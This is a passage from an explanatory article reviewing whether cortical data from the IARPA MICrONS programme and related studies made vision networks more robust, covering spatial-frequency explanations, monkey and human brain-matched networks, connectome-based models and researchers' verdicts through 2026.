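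The most important objection was that nobody could say why the method worked. The first reviewer asked what the mouse similarities contained that an ordinary network lacked, and how knowing this would help anyone build a better one. The reviewer called noise and adversarial perturbations reasonable first tests but said they revealed little about how mouse and machine vision differ. The reviewer suggested rotating objects in three dimensions or changing the lighting, and training a network on the similarities alone to see where it failed. The final paper includes none of these experiments.

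NeurIPS accepted the paper on the assumption that the team would address the reviewers' points. On one of these, Li and colleagues conceded that it was "unclear which aspects of neural representation make it work", and called this the most important question. They planned to compare the features that regularized and ordinary networks rely on, and to look for the subset of neurons that produced the benefit. Other researchers later examined whether the regularized networks simply relied more on coarse detail than on fine detail.

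They also said that neural regularization should help networks learn from few examples and cope with new kinds of images, both of which were much closer to what IARPA had asked for. They reported encouraging preliminary results on both but gave no figures. They hoped that researchers would eventually understand what made the mouse data useful and build that principle into networks directly, without recording from thousands of neurons.

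## Did cortical data improve AI? Later tests and verdicts, 2020–2026

In 2019, Tolias's group could not explain why a classifier trained to match mouse V1 coped better with noise. In 2023, the group (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues) proposed in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* that training on the mouse data had made the network rely less on fine detail.

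### Coarse and fine detail

Any image is the sum of broad and narrow striped patterns of light and dark. Spatial frequency measures how many stripes fit into a given width. Low frequencies carry coarse shapes, and high frequencies carry edges and texture. Photographs have most of their contrast at low frequencies, while random noise, which changes every pixel separately, does the most damage at high frequencies. A network that relies on coarse shapes should therefore be less affected by noise.

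Li and colleagues first found that a few components accounted for most of the structure in the mouse similarities, and that these components corresponded to coarse patterns in the images. They then tested the classifier on 15 common corruptions. It improved most on the three kinds of random noise, and less on corruptions such as fog and blur.

The researchers also built hybrid images, which combined the frequencies below a chosen cut-off from one photograph, say of a cat, with those above it from another, say of a truck. Raising the cut-off made the image more cat and less truck. The reversal frequency is the cut-off at which the network is equally likely to classify the image as either. On a scale where 1 is the finest detail the pixels can hold, it was 0.528 for an ordinary classifier and 0.371 for the one regularized with mouse data, so the mouse-regularized network needed less of the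 cat's detail to classify the image as a cat.

Mouse eyesight is a plausible reason. A typical neuron in mouse V1 prefers about 0.04 cycles (pairs of light and dark stripes) per degree of the visual field. The photographs in the 2019 experiment were about 67.5 degrees high, so that is 0.04 × 67.5 = 2.7 cycles over the height of a picture. Detail that coarse can show an object's outline but not its texture.

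If coarse vision fully explains the robustness, mouse data is unnecessary. Li and colleagues put a fixed blurring filter in front of an ordinary ResNet18 and trained it on CIFAR-10 in colour, with no brain data. They compared it with nine published networks, seven trained to resist adversarial perturbations and two to resist corruptions. The blurred network was about as robust as several of these. When the researchers varied the amount of blur and plotted corruption accuracy against reversal frequency, most of the nine lay close to the resulting curve, though the two trained for corruptions did better. Too much blur hurt accuracy. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, the published networks lay further from the curve, so frequency explains less there.

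The mouse-regularized classifier is missing from this comparison because it was trained on greyscale images. A greyscale network with a blurring filter would have shown whether the recordings added anything that blur could not. The evidence suggests that the mouse data shifted the network towards coarse detail and that such a shift can make a network more robust. It is still unknown how much of the mouse data's benefit this shift explains.

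The 2023 paper also reports a larger benefit against adversarial perturbations than the 2019 paper. The average smallest per-pixel change needed for a successful attack rose from 1.34 to 3.09 steps on the 256-level brightness scale. The two papers' figures are not comparable, however, because the 2023 attacks had to produce a wrong answer chosen in advance, whereas any wrong answer counted in 2019.

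### Monkeys and people

Monkeys see much finer detail than mice, which makes them a useful check. In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) trained a VGG19 network to classify small photographs while also predicting how 458 neurons in monkey V1 responded to about 24,000 images. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by 9%, according to a table in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a review of how neuroscience might make AI safer. Training with shuffled recordings did not produce this benefit.

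Li and colleagues ran their frequency tests on this network too. The reversal frequency fell only from 0.426 to 0.376, a third of the shift they had found with mouse data. They suspected that monkey V1 also carries robust features that are not coarse, and noted that the monkey-trained network gave more weight to the parts of a picture that attract attention.

Robustness and frequency are also connected in networks trained without brain data. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) examined networks trained on adversarial perturbations. Units in these networks preferred somewhat lower frequencies than units in ordinary networks, closer to the preferences of monkey neurons. This correlation doesn't establish whether the change in frequency preference made the networks robust.

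In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) put a fixed layer of V1-like filters in front of a ResNet18 and varied the filters' mix of sizes and frequencies, holding most other things constant. One version used the mix that physiologists had measured in monkeys, and the other used a uniform mix over the same range. The uniform version was 8.7% less accurate on corrupted images, in relative terms, and the monkey-based version was better on all 15 types of corruption.

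Barbulescu and colleagues argued that blurring alone could not explain this, since both versions had similar numbers of high-frequency filters and the monkey version was slightly better on clean images. Their own analysis weakens the argument a little, because the filters that most influenced the rest of the monkey version were tuned to somewhat lower frequencies. The source of the data matters more for judging MICrONS, because the measurements came from studies published between 1976 and 2002, before the programme began. Cox, who led the Harvard team, had co-written the 2020 paper that introduced this kind of network, and that paper also used published measurements of monkey V1.

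Shao, Ren and colleagues made the most direct challenge to the frequency explanation in May 2026, in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They studied networks trained to match brain scans of people looking at photographs. Each network was matched to one of seven visual areas, from V1 up to an area where the temporal and occipital lobes meet. The higher the area, the more robust the network was to adversarial perturbations. Networks matched to shuffled scans or random signals were less robust. Li and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that areas beyond V1 would help more.

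The more robust of these networks also relied more on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The correlation was 0.98 for a band of medium frequencies (28 to 56 cycles) that people depend on to recognise objects. Shao and colleagues then tried to produce the robustness without brain data, by scrambling all but the chosen frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images.

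Networks pushed towards the medium band became less robust than ordinary ones, despite the near-perfect correlation. Networks pushed towards low frequencies improved modestly at best, even though their reliance on low frequencies increased much more than in the brain-matched networks. Their internal responses also didn't become much more like the brain's. Shao and colleagues concluded that the frequency shift is mostly a by-product of learning brain-like representations.

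This limits the blur explanation but doesn't refute it for mice. The networks in the 2026 study matched human brain scans at a late layer, and the extra benefit came from areas well above V1. The 2019 classifier matched mouse V1, which is coarse to begin with, at an early layer. A blurring filter also removes fine detail from every image the network receives, including most of a fine-grained attack, while scrambling part of the training set only trains the network to rely less on such detail. Blur may therefore explain most of the benefit from mouse V1 but little of the benefit from higher human areas.

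### IARPA's closing claims

In its summary of the finished programme, IARPA says that by mid-2019 the programme had shown, for the first time, that an algorithm drawing on neuroscience could "outperform the state of the art". It also says the teams ultimately delivered algorithms with "improved robustness to noise" on difficult problems of visual scene analysis. IARPA names no paper or benchmark for either claim, and refers readers to Google Scholar for the programme's publications.

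Both are most likely based on the 2019 mouse experiment. IARPA paid for it, the year fits, and robustness to noise was its main result. This is an inference, and IARPA may have meant something else, such as an unpublished round of its own tests.

If the inference is right, the first claim is too strong. Li and colleagues reported in 2019 that the best defence against adversarial perturbations still far outperformed their classifier. The second claim is better supported, since accuracy under heavy noise more than doubled. But the test used tiny greyscale images of single objects, so "scene analysis" is a generous description.

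Neither claim concerns learning from few examples, which was the programme's purpose. In its January 2022 fact sheet, IARPA still described human-like performance from sparse data as something it expected from future algorithms.

### What the finished brain map has added

The programme's main papers appeared in Nature in 2025, four years after it ended. The data set they describe covers more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses (the junctions between neurons), with recordings from about 75,000 neurons in the same mouse. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, and used about 12,000 neurons with both wiring and activity data.

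*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding and colleagues, 2025), one of the Nature papers, reports something close to the kind of rule that IARPA had hoped for. Neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, both within and between layers and areas. Even after the researchers allowed for which fibres lay close together, what a neuron responds to helped to predict its connections, although where in the visual field it responds did not.

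Ding and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, whose units feed signals back to one another, on a simple classification task. The same wiring pattern emerged, about as strongly as in the mouse. This suggests the pattern is useful for computation. It may also mean that engineers would gain little from building it in, because ordinary training already produces it.

Another of the papers presented a foundation model of mouse visual cortex, a large model that predicts neural activity and that researchers can adapt to individual animals. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes using it as a digital twin of the MICrONS mouse and reports that it accurately predicted responses to films, still pictures and artificial patterns. So far the model is a tool for neuroscience. It could help machine learning by supplying cleaner targets for neural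 regularization, since the full benefit of that method in 2019 depended on a much smaller predictive model.

Several groups have now built networks from the wiring itself. In *BioNIC*, Prasanth and Tivnan (2026) built a network that allowed connections only where one column of mouse V1 had synapses. It scored 59.8% at recognising seven emotions in small greyscale photographs of faces, against 60.2% for a standard convolutional network. Lifting the restriction on connections lowered the score by an average of one percentage point over three runs. Prasanth and Tivnan did not test random connections of the same density, so this small benefit may have come from having fewer connections rather than from the mouse's particular ones.

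Shakiba and colleagues reported much larger gains. They trained recurrent networks of 312 units on three simple decision tasks and added different kinds of MICrONS data. The table gives the accuracy of five of their eleven versions, averaged over 20 runs. "Communicability" measures how easily signals can pass between two neurons by all available routes.

| Network | Inference | Noisy perception | Go/no-go |
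|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent network | 0.625 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| With the neurons' real positions | 0.787 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| With positions, and a penalty for departing from the mouse's communicability | 0.758 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| The same, with starting weights from recorded activity | 0.985 | 0.880 | 0.951 |
| The same, with those weights shuffled among pairs of neurons | 0.963 | 0.847 | 0.951 |

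Nearly all the improvement came from the starting weights, which Shakiba and colleagues calculated from how strongly pairs of neurons were active together. The penalty based on the connectome added nothing in this comparison. Shuffling the starting weights made no significant difference either, so the network seems to have benefited from a good set of values, whichever neurons they belonged to. But in a further check, values redrawn at random from the same distribution worked less well, which is hard to reconcile with the shuffling result.

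The baseline is also weak. After ten passes through the training data, the ordinary network still performed at chance on the go/no-go task, which only requires responding to one signal and not to another. The experiment shows that cortical data can help a network that is failing to learn, but well-tuned artificial starting weights might do the same.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome-to-Function*, asked which features of cortical wiring suit which task. They trained a program on the wiring of 498 small columns from the MICrONS map and used it to generate similar circuits. They then kept each circuit's connections fixed and trained only an output layer. One finding was that circuits with more two-way connections had better memory. The study compared cortical circuits with one another, so it doesn't show whether they outperform artificial ones.

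Research on fruit flies, whose connectomes are more complete, shows how much depends on the choice of control. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), a network with real fly wiring seemed to have an advantage over a randomly wired one. The result changed substantially when the researchers gave the networks an equal starting point and used random wiring that kept each neuron's number of connections. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) is more favourable to real wiring, which did slightly but consistently better than randomised versions with the same total length of wiring.

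### Verdicts

Some of the most sober assessments come from people who worked on MICrONS. In their 2023 paper on spatial frequency, Tolias and his co-authors conceded that ways to turn biological data directly into better machine learning "are largely absent", though they still presented neural regularization as a demonstration that neuroscience can help.

He is also an author of the 2024 review, in which Mineault and colleagues tried to estimate how much brain data could achieve under good conditions. They used a robust artificial network as a stand-in for the brain, because they could record from it without noise and as often as they liked. They then trained a second network to match its internal responses. With the smallest training set, accuracy under attack was 45% for ordinary training, 62% with matching and 68% with adversarial training. Combining matching with adversarial training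 added at most one percentage point, and they thought engineers might get the same gain by doubling the computing power. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, adding noise to the responses reduced the benefit and eventually removed it.

They concluded that the direct path from neural data to robust networks is "rather narrow", and criticised most papers in the field for comparing brain-trained networks only with unprotected ones. They were more hopeful that understanding how the brain forms robust representations would inspire new algorithms, which is closer to what IARPA had wanted.

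Shakiba and colleagues are more enthusiastic. They see cortical data as a way to improve networks without making them larger, though they acknowledge that their tasks were simple.

Vision models trained without cortical recordings have caught up with people on part of what IARPA asked for. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, note that models now outperform people on some kinds of image corruption. The main model they tested was trained on about two billion captioned pictures. Given only the names of 16 categories, it correctly sorted 78% of a set of distorted photographs, sketches and silhouettes. This task resembles the programme's Phase 3 test of recognition despite distortion. The result is weak evidence about one-shot learning, because the training pictures probably included many examples of every category.

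The models also make different mistakes from people, which matters because IARPA's testers took human judgement as their standard. Wolff and colleagues measured how well a model's errors agree with people's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same images. Their model scored 0.28. Blurring the test images raised its score to 0.37 without further training, the highest result yet on that benchmark. The best amount of blur roughly matched human sensitivity to fine detail at short viewing times, which psychologists had measured by 1979.
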